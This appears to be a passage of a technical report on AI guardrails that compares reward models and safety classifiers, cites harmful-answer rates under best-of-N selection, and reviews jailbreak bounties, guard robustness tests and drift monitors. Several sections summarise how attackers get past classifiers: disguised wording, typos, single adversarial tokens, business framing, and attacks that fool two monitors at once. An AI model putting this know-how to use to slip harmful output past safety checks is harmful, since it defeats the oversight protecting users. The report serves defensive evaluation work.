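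A reward model's ranking accuracy on typical pairs of answers is weak evidence of how well it ranks the highest-scoring answers. With 256 candidates, the chosen answer comes on average from the top 0.4% of the language model's answers by score, and a test set with a few answers per prompt contains hardly any of these.

### A test with 714 harmful prompts

Wachi and colleagues then tested real models. They took 714 prompts from three public sets of harmful requests and had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, write 256 answers to each. Llama Guard 3 passed the answers it rated at least 95% likely to be safe, and a reward model picked the highest-scoring of those. Another classifier, from the HarmBench project, judged whether the chosen answer was harmful.

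The team ran the test with two reward models, using the same answers, filter and harm labels each time. One was Beaver-7B, which Dai and colleagues trained to score helpfulness, and the other was the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-V2. The percentages are shares of the prompts for which the system returned an answer:

| Reward model | Candidates | Harmful answer returned | No acceptable candidate had passed | A harmful candidate outscored the acceptable ones |
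|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0% |
| Beaver | 256 | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Skywork | 256 | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |

(The last two columns don't always add up to the third because of rounding.)

With 256 candidates, an acceptable answer nearly always passed the filter, so most of the harmful answers that Beaver selected were avoidable. Beaver's high scores for these answers make sense for a model that learned to score only helpfulness. Skywork-V2 is a general preference model and may have learned to give refusals higher scores in such cases.

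The team repeated the Beaver test with ShieldGemma-2B, a Google safety classifier, as the filter. Harmful answers rose less, from 12.1% to 14.8% of answered prompts. But the share of prompts for which no candidate passed the filter fell from 14% to 1%, so harmful answers rose from roughly 10% to roughly 15% of all prompts. An operator who looks only at answered prompts could miss part of the increase.

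These rates depend on the HarmBench classifier's judgements, which Wachi and colleagues don't treat as ground truth. Selection might favour answers that HarmBench wrongly flags, just as it favours answers that Llama Guard wrongly passes. The Beaver result has some separate support, since GPT-5 mini, which scored answers for both safety and usefulness, also gave Beaver's choices lower scores as N rose. All the prompts were harmful requests, so harmful answers would be a much smaller share of live traffic.

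Unsafe choices are easier to identify in robotics, because a simulator can establish whether an action breaks a safety rule. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a robot-control model propose up to 75 actions at a time. A second simulator, with deliberate errors, predicted what each action would do. In one test, the system discarded the actions that this faulty simulator predicted to be unsafe and chose the most useful of the rest. It chose an unsafe action in 95 decisions when it had 5 candidates and in 161 when it had 75.

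The overall results were milder. In the main experiment, which used a weighted score for safety and progress, increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 75 reduced the share of runs with a safety violation from 10.3% to 9.1%, averaged over 60 tasks and three kinds of simulator error. With an accurate simulator, the share fell to 4.5%. The simulator errors therefore removed most of the average benefit of selection, and violations rose sharply on some tasks.

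### Generating fewer candidates

The simplest remedy is to sample fewer answers. In Wachi and colleagues' test, sending a single answer that passed the filter would have cut the share of harmful answers from Beaver's 13.4% to 9.1%. But the operator would lose the benefits of reranking, which can be large, as they were for GopherCite.

Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm, HedgeTune, for finding the best N, the number of answers to sample. The operator collects a set of answers and scores each one with both the live reward model and a more trustworthy scorer, such as a stronger model that would be too expensive to run on every request. HedgeTune then calculates the N at which the average trusted score stops rising. In some cases it is best not to select at all, because choosing answers by the reward model's score lowers true quality as soon as N exceeds 1.

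HedgeTune relies on a theorem that quality changes direction at most once as the number of candidates, N, grows. The theorem can't hold for every reward model. Suppose the bottom half of answers by score are bad, the next 40% are good, the next 9.9% are bad and the top 0.1% are good. The chance of returning a good answer is 40% with one candidate, 61% with three, 5% with 50 and 63% with 1,000, so quality rises, falls and rises again. Real reward models may seldom behave like this, but an operator should still measure results at several values of N, including the one the live system will use.

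### Using a better ranking model

Replacing Beaver with Skywork-V2 halved the share of harmful answers without changing the filter. Choosing with Skywork-V2 also did better than sending a single answer, while keeping the benefit of choosing among many. This is probably the first remedy to try, since swapping one published reward model for another takes little work.

To compare candidate reward models, a tester can label a large sample of answers that passed the filter and look at the highest-scoring ones. For any high score, the tester multiplies N, the number of answers the system samples, by the fraction of all answers that are harmful, pass the filter and score higher, then does the same for acceptable answers. If the result is well above one for harmful answers and well below one for acceptable answers, the system will probably return a harmful answer. Such high scores are rare, so the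 tester needs many answers per prompt and should label mostly the highest-scoring ones. Harmful answers found this way are also useful for adversarial training.

Skywork-V2's good result applies only to the conditions tested. Wachi and colleagues point out that a favourable upper tail at up to 256 candidates doesn't guarantee one with more candidates. The result also depends on the language model, because a new version may write harmful answers in a style that the reward model overrates.

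### Staying closer to a random choice

A system that chose at random among the answers that pass the filter would return harmful ones about as often as they occur in that group, however many candidates it sampled, but it would get no benefit from ranking. Several methods compromise between choosing at random and always choosing the highest-scoring answer. In soft best-of-N, each candidate's chance of selection is proportional to *e* raised to a multiple of its score, so a high score makes an answer more likely to be selected, but not certain.

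In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that best-of-N gets worse once N passes a critical point. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, limits how much selection can raise any answer's probability, and they prove that it doesn't keep getting worse as N grows. They also prove that no selection method can fully make up for an inaccurate reward model, and that the possible loss is greatest when the language model rarely writes good answers.

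Wachi and colleagues adapted the idea to answers that have passed a filter. Compared with a random choice, their method multiplies each answer's chance of selection by

max(0, (score − λ)/β)

The operator chooses β, and a larger value keeps the selection closer to random. The system then sets λ so that the chances add up to 100%. Before doing this, it caps extreme scores so that no single overrated answer can dominate. If a fraction κ of the answers that pass are harmful, the chance of returning a harmful one is at most

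κ + √((C − 1) · κ(1 − κ))

where C is 1 for a random choice and can't exceed 1 plus the range of the capped scores divided by β. This limit doesn't depend on N. But it can be far above κ. If κ is 1% and C is 2, the limit is about 11%. That is much better than the 92% that the simple case gives at 256 candidates, but it would be a poor guarantee for a service that needed to stay near 1%.

In the test with 714 prompts, this method kept Beaver's rate of harmful answers closer to the rate from choosing at random. With Skywork-V2, it returned harmful answers for 8.7% of prompts, compared with 6.8% for ordinary best-of-N. Skywork-V2's top-scoring answers were safer than average, so choosing them less often lost some of that advantage.

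In the robot experiments, soft selection helped with all three kinds of simulator error when the best setting was used for each. It cut violations from 7.8% to 5.2% in one case and from 9.8% to 8.2% in another. No single setting was best for all three, so an operator would have to tune it on labelled examples. Khattar and colleagues also tried changing the weights given to safety and progress, which helped on some tasks but made both measures worse under one kind of error.

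Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that the earlier method, which Block helped to develop, is too conservative because it holds back good unusual answers along with bad ones. They lower the scores only of answers that look unfamiliar to the reward model. A small second network learns to reproduce the reward model's internal activity on ordinary answers. It does this badly on unfamiliar ones, so the system subtracts a multiple of the network's error from the score. The researchers trained the network on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and tested it there and on two harder sets. The table shows the share of correct answers with 512 candidates:

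| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty helped on all three tests. But on the two harder ones, the system did best when it chose the most familiar answer without using the reward model, so this reward model was a poor guide. The tests also measured correctness rather than harm. A fluent, conventional answer to a harmful request may look familiar, in which case the penalty would do little to stop it.

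Whether softer selection will help depends on the reward model. An operator can check by running several hundred harmful prompts through the live filter and comparing how often the first passing answer and the highest-scoring answer are harmful. If the highest-scoring answer is harmful more often, the operator should replace the reward model, reduce N or soften the selection. If it is harmful less often, as with Skywork-V2, softening would probably make the system less safe.

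## Using a purpose-trained safety classifier instead

Much of the work described so far adds what a preference reward model lacks as a guardrail, such as harmful examples and a fixed boundary. A safety classifier has both from the start because its developers train it on texts labelled safe or unsafe.

### What labels teach and what they cost

A typical classifier gives each text a score *z*, and σ(*z*) is its estimated probability of harm. With a label *y* of 1 for harmful text and 0 for harmless text, training reduces

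Loss = −y · log σ(z) − (1 − y) · log(1 − σ(z))

This loss depends on each text's own score rather than on the difference between two scores, so training fixes the zero point of the scale. The label terms in a cost model's loss have the same effect.

However, the classifier doesn't learn to tell a useless reply from an excellent one, because both get the same "safe" label. It also isn't taught that some harmful answers are much worse than others unless the labels include severity.

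Harm labels take more preparation to collect than preference comparisons. Annotators can say which answer they prefer without a definition of "better", but they need a written definition of harm to label consistently. Harmful examples are also scarce in ordinary text, so developers have to search for them, generate them or pay people to write them.

### Redwood's injury filter

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt by Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to build a filter that would almost never fail. The task was deliberately simple. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one, and a classifier had to reject any continuation that introduced a physical injury to a character. Injury stood in for a catastrophe that a real system must never cause.

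The team began with 166,210 labelled passages from fan fiction. They picked story openings that were likely to lead to injuries, which raised the share of injurious passages to 10%, compared with 2.4% in a later random sample. Contractors could label a passage "unsure", and the classifier learned to treat those passages as injurious.

Three rounds of adversarial training followed. In the first, contractors wrote passages that they thought were injurious but the classifier scored as safe, which gave 1,492 training examples. The second added 12,514 machine-written paraphrases, and the third added 4,904 passages that contractors had revised using a purpose-built tool. People disagreed about what counted as injurious, even for a harm this simple. Labellers judged only 46% of the first batch injurious, although its writers had been trying to describe injuries.

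To set the threshold, the team had contractors compare filtered story continuations with unfiltered ones. It chose the strictest setting at which it could be confident that people would prefer the filtered text at least 48% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. The resulting threshold was about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, far below the usual classifier default of 0.5.

| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
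|---|---|---|
| Misses among 2,447 injurious passages | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless passages rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Average time for a person to find a failure, unaided | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The first two rows come from a test on 100,033 ordinary passages. Two misses in 2,447 is a rate of 0.08%, though at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 0.26%. The adversarial training made no measurable difference to this rate. A test on ordinary text alone would therefore have shown neither the benefit of the three rounds nor how easily people could still beat the filter. One person working without the tool, at 44 minutes per failure, would find about 11 failures in an eight-hour day.

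The miss rate was low largely because of the task. When the filter rejected a sentence, the language model wrote another, so rejecting a quarter of harmless sentences mattered very little. A chatbot that refused a quarter of its users' harmless requests would be close to useless.

The time contractors took to find failures may also make the final classifier look more robust than it was. The failures they found later tended to be borderline cases, such as a passage that only implied an earlier death, but Redwood's own researchers used the same tool to find failures with direct injuries. Ziegler and colleagues expected a larger classifier to make fewer mistakes but not to change their overall conclusions.

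In September 2022 Ziegler, writing as dmz, published a retrospective, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. It acknowledges that the team didn't achieve its original aim of building a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injurious continuation. The team thought success would have been the first demonstration of a deep learning system avoiding a hard-to-define catastrophe with extremely high reliability.

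### Training from written rules

Redwood paid people to label every example. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, replaced most of that work with synthetic data. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, for example, the constitution permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals.

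A language model without safety training wrote requests and answers for each category, and the category served as the label. The team then expanded the set by translating and paraphrasing the examples and adding known types of jailbreak. They also added a large pool of harmless text to limit false rejects. For an early version, that pool included preference datasets, which the team used only as examples of ordinary conversation. When the policy changes, developers can edit the rules and generate new data without hiring annotators again. However, mistakes in the rules, or in how the language model interprets them, become mistakes in the labels.

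One classifier checked the user's request and another checked the answer as the language model generated it. Sharma and colleagues trained the output classifier to predict, after every token, whether the whole answer would be harmful, so unlike an ordinary reward model, it was trained on unfinished answers. If the prediction passed a threshold, the system stopped the answer.

The researchers tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a field. They focused on these methods because a person without expertise would need many correct answers in a row to build a weapon. If an attacker had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6%. A universal jailbreak removes this protection because the steps are no longer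 independent.

About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Nine reports reached that level on more than six questions, but the team believes many high-scoring answers exploited the automated grading and were less useful than their scores implied. Participants also found a fault in the surrounding software, which sent up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. An assessor should therefore test the complete system, not just the classifier.

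The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for practical use. The team then built a version that needed less computation and had a much larger set of permitted categories, and tested it on chemical weapons alone. The classifiers cut the success rate of 5,681 automated jailbreak attempts, of kinds left out of training, from 86% to under 5%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and computation rose by 23.7%. Wrongful refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions. With a wider policy that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the same methods gave a false-reject rate of about 1.74%.

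These results come from different systems. The prototype withstood human attackers but refused far too many requests, while the more practical version had been tested only against automated attacks.

### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, ran the missing test on low-compute versions. Attackers now had eight target questions. The team called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

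| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Attacks that answered all eight questions | Live traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation (separate input and output classifiers) | 13 | 695,000 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, cheap then expensive | 5 | 569,000 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
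| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

After the previous generation of classifiers was tuned to refuse few harmless requests, attackers found universal jailbreaks, reporting an average of 27 hours' work. The output classifier did not have access to the request, so it could miss a harmful answer whose disguised wording made sense only alongside the question. The fix was to use a single classifier that takes both the request and the answer as input.

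Such disguises also make the language model less capable, which limits their use to an attacker. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, 49% under one attack and 32% under another. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's capability less.

Running a large classifier on all traffic takes a lot of compute, so the two-stage system has a small model read everything and pass on only what looks suspicious. Flagged traffic gets a second check instead of an immediate refusal, so the system can tolerate many false alarms from the small model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's systems have a similar structure, in which a fast first model checks whether a conversation concerns a dangerous topic such as biology.

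In the final version, a linear probe replaces the small model. The probe takes numbers the guarded language model has already computed while writing and adds them up with learned weights to give each token a harm score. In the paper's example, this takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter model. The probe sent about 5.5% of live traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combined the two scores to make the decision.

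Training the probe raised the problem that labels describe whole conversations. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless sentence and only one turns harmful. An ordinary loss would push the probe towards a 50% chance of harm throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time and then weighted the loss at each position *t*:

weight at t = e^(score at t) / sum of e^(score) over all positions

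If two positions in a conversation score −3 and 2, the one scoring 2 gets over 99% of the weight. The probe can therefore score the opening of a harmful conversation as harmless with little penalty, but training heavily penalises a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless conversation.

Probes also make different mistakes from separate classifiers. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges with attackers, a probe's scores correlated less with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone, though the gain is probably a little overstated because the best mix was chosen on the same exchanges used to test it.

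The reduction in computation is the best-supported result. If the previous generation added as much computation as the 2025 version did, the final one adds less than 1%. The refusal rate fell by less than the paper's headline comparison of 0.38% to 0.05% suggests, because the 0.38% comes from the 2025 system. Among the systems in the table, the rate fell from 0.073% to 0.050%, and two of the intermediate designs had lower refusal rates than the final one.

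The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The team also changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests, and the classifiers guarded different language models. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak. But the table also lists no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, and experts outside the bounty programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

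All these figures come from the company that built the classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues say the final system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured its refusal rate on that model's traffic in December 2025, running the system in shadow mode, where it scored live requests without deciding what users saw. Anyone assessing a newer model should ask for figures on that model, since a probe depends on the internals of the language model it was trained with.

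Even at a refusal rate of 0.05%, the service with 10 million daily requests would refuse 5,000 a day. If only 10 of those 10 million requests seek help with a weapon that could kill many people, at least 99.8% of the refusals are wrong. That many wrong refusals may be acceptable to prevent this kind of harm.

### Independent tests of published classifiers

Most operators will use a published classifier instead of building one, and outside tests of these are much less favourable. Bassani and Sanchez (2025), of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested 15 guard models in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*. Simple changes such as typing errors, disguised keywords and veiled expressions got past most of them. A single adversarial token fooled the models 44.5% of the time on average. Attackers can also cause false rejects. In *The Boy Who Cried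 Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) slightly altered harmless images, and four guard models then rejected them in up to 84% of cases.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) compared ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. The best model on the public prompts, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, judged 91.0% of them correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young concludes that published scores can mislead and that buyers should give more weight to how little a model's accuracy drops from public prompts to new ones.

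The gap is a poor measure, however, because the two sets contain different mixes. About 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. A lenient guard does well on harmless prompts, so its accuracy falls on the new set even if it catches exactly the same share of harmful prompts in both. Young also reports each model's accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts over the whole test, which makes it possible to work out how many harmful prompts it caught in each set. The last two columns are ranges because the results for the ten harmless new prompts aren't given separately:

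| Guard model | Correct, public prompts | Correct, new prompts | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83–84% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

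Qwen3Guard's collapse reflects a real drop in performance. But Llama Guard 3, whose accuracy fell by 26 points, caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, so its apparent decline comes from the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts in each set. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, which Young praises for generalising, has the smallest gap between the sets, but that is of little use because it was never accurate. It caught about half of the harmful prompts in each set and wrongly blocked or failed to judge about a third of the harmless ones.

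Young also found that two of the guards sometimes answered the harmful prompt instead of judging it, in 13.6% of responses for NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B and 11.1% for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B. This can happen because these guards are language models that write their verdicts as text, so a reward model that outputs only a number can't fail in this way. The answers are dangerous only if someone can read them, which an operator can prevent by discarding everything except the verdict and blocking the request when there is no valid verdict.

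### Memorised prompts or harder ones

Young suggests that the models whose performance dropped most may have been trained on the public prompts, which researchers call contamination. Those prompts had been available for some time, and a developer gathering jailbreak examples could easily include them. Young acknowledges that the data don't prove this.

The new prompts were also harder. Most public harmful prompts make the request openly, while many of the new ones present it as business or academic work. Young wrote them in styles that seemed likely to succeed. It is also debatable whether some of them are harmful. One printed example is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which most operators would want their chatbot to answer. Annotators agreed closely on the labels, but a guard whose developers define harm differently would score lower for following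 its own policy.

*Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, a comparison of guardrails, attributes failures on new attacks to the narrow range of jailbreaks that developers train on. A guard could therefore fail on a new style of attack even if no test prompts had leaked into its training data.

Harder prompts probably explain most of the general fall, since three guards trained by different organisations all lost between a third and two-thirds of their catch rate. They explain the change in the guards' ranking less well. Qwen3Guard caught the most harmful public prompts of the five guards but fewer of the new ones than WildGuard or the larger Granite model, which suggests it relied more on features of the public collections. This evidence is weak because only 135 of the new prompts were harmful.

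A tester could tell the explanations apart by adding two test sets that Young's design lacks, one of new harmful requests in plain language and one of public requests placed in the business and academic settings. A guard that fails on the plain new requests has probably memorised the public ones or learned their quirks. If it handles the new requests but fails on the second set, the setting is causing the failure. The cause matters less to a buyer than the result, because real attackers will also write new prompts and choose persuasive settings.

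### Verdicts that change with retrieved documents

Guards can also change their verdicts when nobody is attacking them. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system looks up documents related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt for the language model to use in its answer. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether adding harmless Wikipedia passages affects a guard's verdicts. The test covered three versions of Llama Guard and two general language models from OpenAI that were instructed to act as guards.

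Adding five passages changed an average of 10.9% of the guards' verdicts on 6,795 harmful questions. The rate ranged from about 3% for the most consistent guard to 24% for Llama Guard 4. On average, 72% of these changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. When the guards judged answers instead of questions, 8.4% of verdicts changed. People checked 150 of those changes and found that 64% were for the worse.

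For questions, the passages mainly made the guards more lenient. On 1,569 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, about 14% of verdicts changed, but only a third of those changes were for the worse, and false rejects fell overall. An encyclopedia passage seems to make the whole prompt look harmless. The effect resembles accidentally moving the threshold, and an operator who set the threshold using questions without passages would not expect it.

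Adding one document caused most of the verdict changes, and adding more had little further effect. Random documents also changed verdicts, so the problem isn't limited to documents about the harmful subject. Telling the guards to ignore the documents led to fewer changes in several cases, but for four of the five guards, a larger share of the changes on harmful questions was for the worse. Having the larger OpenAI model reason for longer cut changes by only about 0.5 points for questions and 1.5 points for answers.

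A simpler precaution is to give the guard the question and answer without the documents, and to check the documents separately for planted instructions. However, some answers can be judged only alongside the text they refer to. Anthropic's classifiers improved when given the request with the answer, while these guards got worse when given harmless background. The operator therefore has to find out which context helps a particular guard, then set the threshold using the same context the guard will receive in use.

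### Choosing between them

A safety classifier is the better choice when the operator can write down what is forbidden and the harm is serious enough to justify refusing some harmless requests. The operator can use the rules to generate training data, the score has a fixed scale, and reviewers can check errors against the rules. The rise in false rejects from 0.38% to 1.74% suggests that a narrow policy is easier to enforce than a broad one, so several narrow classifiers with their own thresholds may work better than one broad classifier.

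A preference reward model is better than a safety classifier for choosing among acceptable answers, where quality depends on tone, completeness and other things that no rule can capture. It works best after a classifier has removed the forbidden answers, provided that the reward model doesn't rank the few harmful ones that the classifier misses above the acceptable ones.

Saving the cost of labels is a poor reason to use a preference model as the guard, because the operator still needs several hundred labelled harmful examples to set the model's threshold and test it. With those examples and a written policy for generating more, the operator already has much of what it needs to train a small classifier.

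A cost model suits systems that need to measure how harmful a text is, for example to find the least harmful of many candidate answers or to steer an answer away from danger. Some systems can use a classifier's probability instead, but it measures how likely a text is to break a rule, not how serious the violation would be, so an answer that certainly breaks a minor rule can score higher than one that might help someone build a weapon.

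It is unclear whether the classifier also resists attack better than a reward model. Both are usually adapted language models, and attackers have beaten both. The favourable results for classifiers come from a developer that could retrain repeatedly, pay hundreds of attackers and read the internals of its own language model. An operator that reaches the language model only through another company's service can't add a probe, so it must pay for a separate classifier or rely on the provider's. Either way, the operator should test the classifier on new prompts, in the format its system uses, before trusting a published score.

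## Limiting the damage when the guardrail is wrong

Even a well-tested guardrail will make some errors, and most of them will look like ordinary decisions. An operator can try to notice when the guardrail is likely to be wrong, and design the rest of the system so that unnoticed errors do less harm.

### Recognizing inputs the reward model can't judge

If a system could tell that an input was unlike the reward model's training data, it could ignore the score and use a fallback. LeVine and colleagues tried to detect such inputs from the scores alone. They adapted the energy score, which researchers had developed for classifiers. For a prompt with answers A and B,

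energy = −log(e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Energy is high when a classifier's scores for all classes are low. The score for a class tends to rise as an input looks more like the training examples of that class, so high energy suggests that the input doesn't resemble the training examples of any class.

If a reward model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 0.5, the energy is −2.2. Lowering both scores by 3 points raises the energy to 0.8, but the model still predicts that people prefer A 82% of the time. Energy therefore depends on the overall level of the scores, which the model's confidence ignores, and LeVine and colleagues found that energy detected scrambled text better than confidence did. But Bradley–Terry training doesn't fix that level for a given prompt, so high energy may reflect an arbitrary constant rather than an unusual input. Two poor answers to a familiar question also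 have high energy.

The team tested the method on the English summaries and their translations:

| Translated text | AUROC | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 72.8% | 71.5% |
| Prompts only | 63.1% | 71.5% |
| Both | 77.1% | 60.2% |

AUROC is the chance that the detector ranks a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. The false-positive rate is usually the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags when its threshold catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. (Some researchers use the same label for the share of unfamiliar inputs missed when the detector accepts 95% of familiar ones, which would be about as discouraging.)

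Suppose 200 of 10,000 requests are unfamiliar. Even at the best of these rates, a detector that caught 190 of the unfamiliar requests would also flag about 5,900 familiar ones, so only about 3% of its flags would be correct.

Detection became easier as the text became stranger. Translated text was about as hard to detect as text with 15% of its words scrambled, a level at which the reward model was overconfident. The detector is therefore weak when operators most need it. But it uses only the reward model's scores, so it works even when the developer keeps the training data and internals secret. An operator with full access could try a method that uses the model's internal activity, like the familiarity penalty that Yu and colleagues tested.

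### Disagreement among several reward models

Another approach is to score each answer with several reward models, called an ensemble, and treat disagreement as a warning. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons. The models differed only in the random starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the training data. The team combined their scores by taking the average, by taking the lowest, or by subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. These methods can choose different answers:

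| Answer | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| B | 9, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.6 | 1 | −2.5 |

Answer B wins on the average because one model badly overrates it. The other two methods choose A.

Coste's team used small reward models to choose among up to 12,500 answers, and a much larger reward model supplied the "true" scores, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment. With accurate labels, ensembles raised the true score of the chosen answers by about 30% compared with a single reward model. The improvement was about 75% when the team flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. As the number of candidates grew, quality didn't fall with the lowest score or the variance penalty, but it did with the plain average and flipped labels.

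Randomly flipped labels are a fairly easy test, because they contain no pattern for all five models to learn, but human judges make systematic mistakes, such as preferring longer answers. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on human comparisons and reached a less favourable conclusion. They also tested whether it matters that reward models share a base, the language model that developers build them from.

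The researchers trained five base models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of text each model saw. They then built five reward models from each base. On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models of a given size were almost equally accurate. But when two reward models with different bases each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Reward models also overrated the answers picked by other reward models with the same base.

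Ensembles with different bases worked better than ensembles with a single base. In one test on summaries, a larger reward model scored the selected summary above an unselected one 85.3% of the time for summaries selected by a single reward model, 87.3% for those selected by an ensemble with one base, and 90% for those selected by an ensemble with five bases.

All members of an ensemble shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models against the ensembles, the share of helpful answers written as lists rose to about 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length and copied about twice as much from the source. Language models trained for factual consistency instead wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. These examples may be extreme, because reinforcement learning optimizes for high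 scores more strongly than a live system that samples a few answers.

Reward models in an ensemble make the same errors partly because they learn from the same comparisons, so each can pick up and exaggerate the same slight tendency in that data. Models built on a common base also start with the same internal representation of text. On inputs far from the training data, they may all generalize in the same wrong way. Disagreement between the models can therefore reveal an error that only one of them makes, but a harmful answer that they all overrate will get a high score and no warning.

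Ensembles that use less computing may make this worse. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs in which several scoring layers share one network, the component that Eisenstein and colleagues found most useful to vary. An operator who can't train new base models could combine published reward models from different families, though these may have learned from the same public preference data.

The scores also need a common scale before an operator combines them. If one reward model gives two answers scores of 3 and 1, and another gives them 13 and 11, the lowest score always comes from the first model and the second has no effect. Eisenstein and colleagues corrected this by adding a small penalty to the training loss, proportional to

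(r(chosen) + r(rejected))²

The penalty pushes the two scores in each pair to opposite sides of zero, so zero marks the middle of the pair rather than the boundary between harmless and harmful.

### Watching for changes after release

An operator can also monitor a guardrail's scores as a group. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to compare a classifier's most recent 100 or 200 scores with a reference set from normal traffic. The statistic is the largest gap between the shares of the two sets that fall below any one score. If 90% of normal scores but only 60% of recent ones are below 0.1, the statistic is at least 0.3. The monitor raises an alarm when the statistic passes a limit, which Leong set using streams of harmless prompts.

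Leong tested four classifiers, including Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, on streams of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 changed ones. The five kinds of change included paraphrased harmful prompts and harmful prompts in Singlish. In 86.8% of 800 runs, the alarm went off after the change and did not go off on a matching stream with no change. The other runs all had an early or false alarm. With the 100-score window, the alarm went off an average of about 40 prompts after the change.

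Live changes are much harder to detect, because traffic rarely switches from harmless to mostly harmful all at once. In a simulation where only some prompts changed, those prompts had to make up 20% of traffic before the monitor detected the change 80% of the time. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, detected a 4% share after about 930 prompts. In this report's example service, 0.1% of requests are harmful, so even a tenfold increase would bring them to 1%, below the smallest share in the simulation.

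Varied but harmless traffic can also set off the alarm. When Leong mixed code, creative writing and longer conversations into the traffic, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the alarm limit using a representative sample lowered the rate to 2.6%. For CUSUM, two runs of this test gave false-alarm rates of about 100% and 6.6%, so its reliability on mixed traffic is unclear.

The monitor detects changes in scores, not errors, so it can miss an attack that makes harmful prompts score like harmless ones. Leong took 22 prompts that had fooled one classifier and fed them to it as a stream. The monitor failed to detect them in 38 of 40 runs.

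Comparing the classifier with a second one worked better. For 37 of 49 attacked prompts that the first classifier scored as safe, its disagreement with Llama Guard 3 was unusually large. An attacker who knows about both classifiers can sometimes defeat this check. Leong's attack, which had access to the internals of two closely related classifiers, got 6 of 13 prompts past both.

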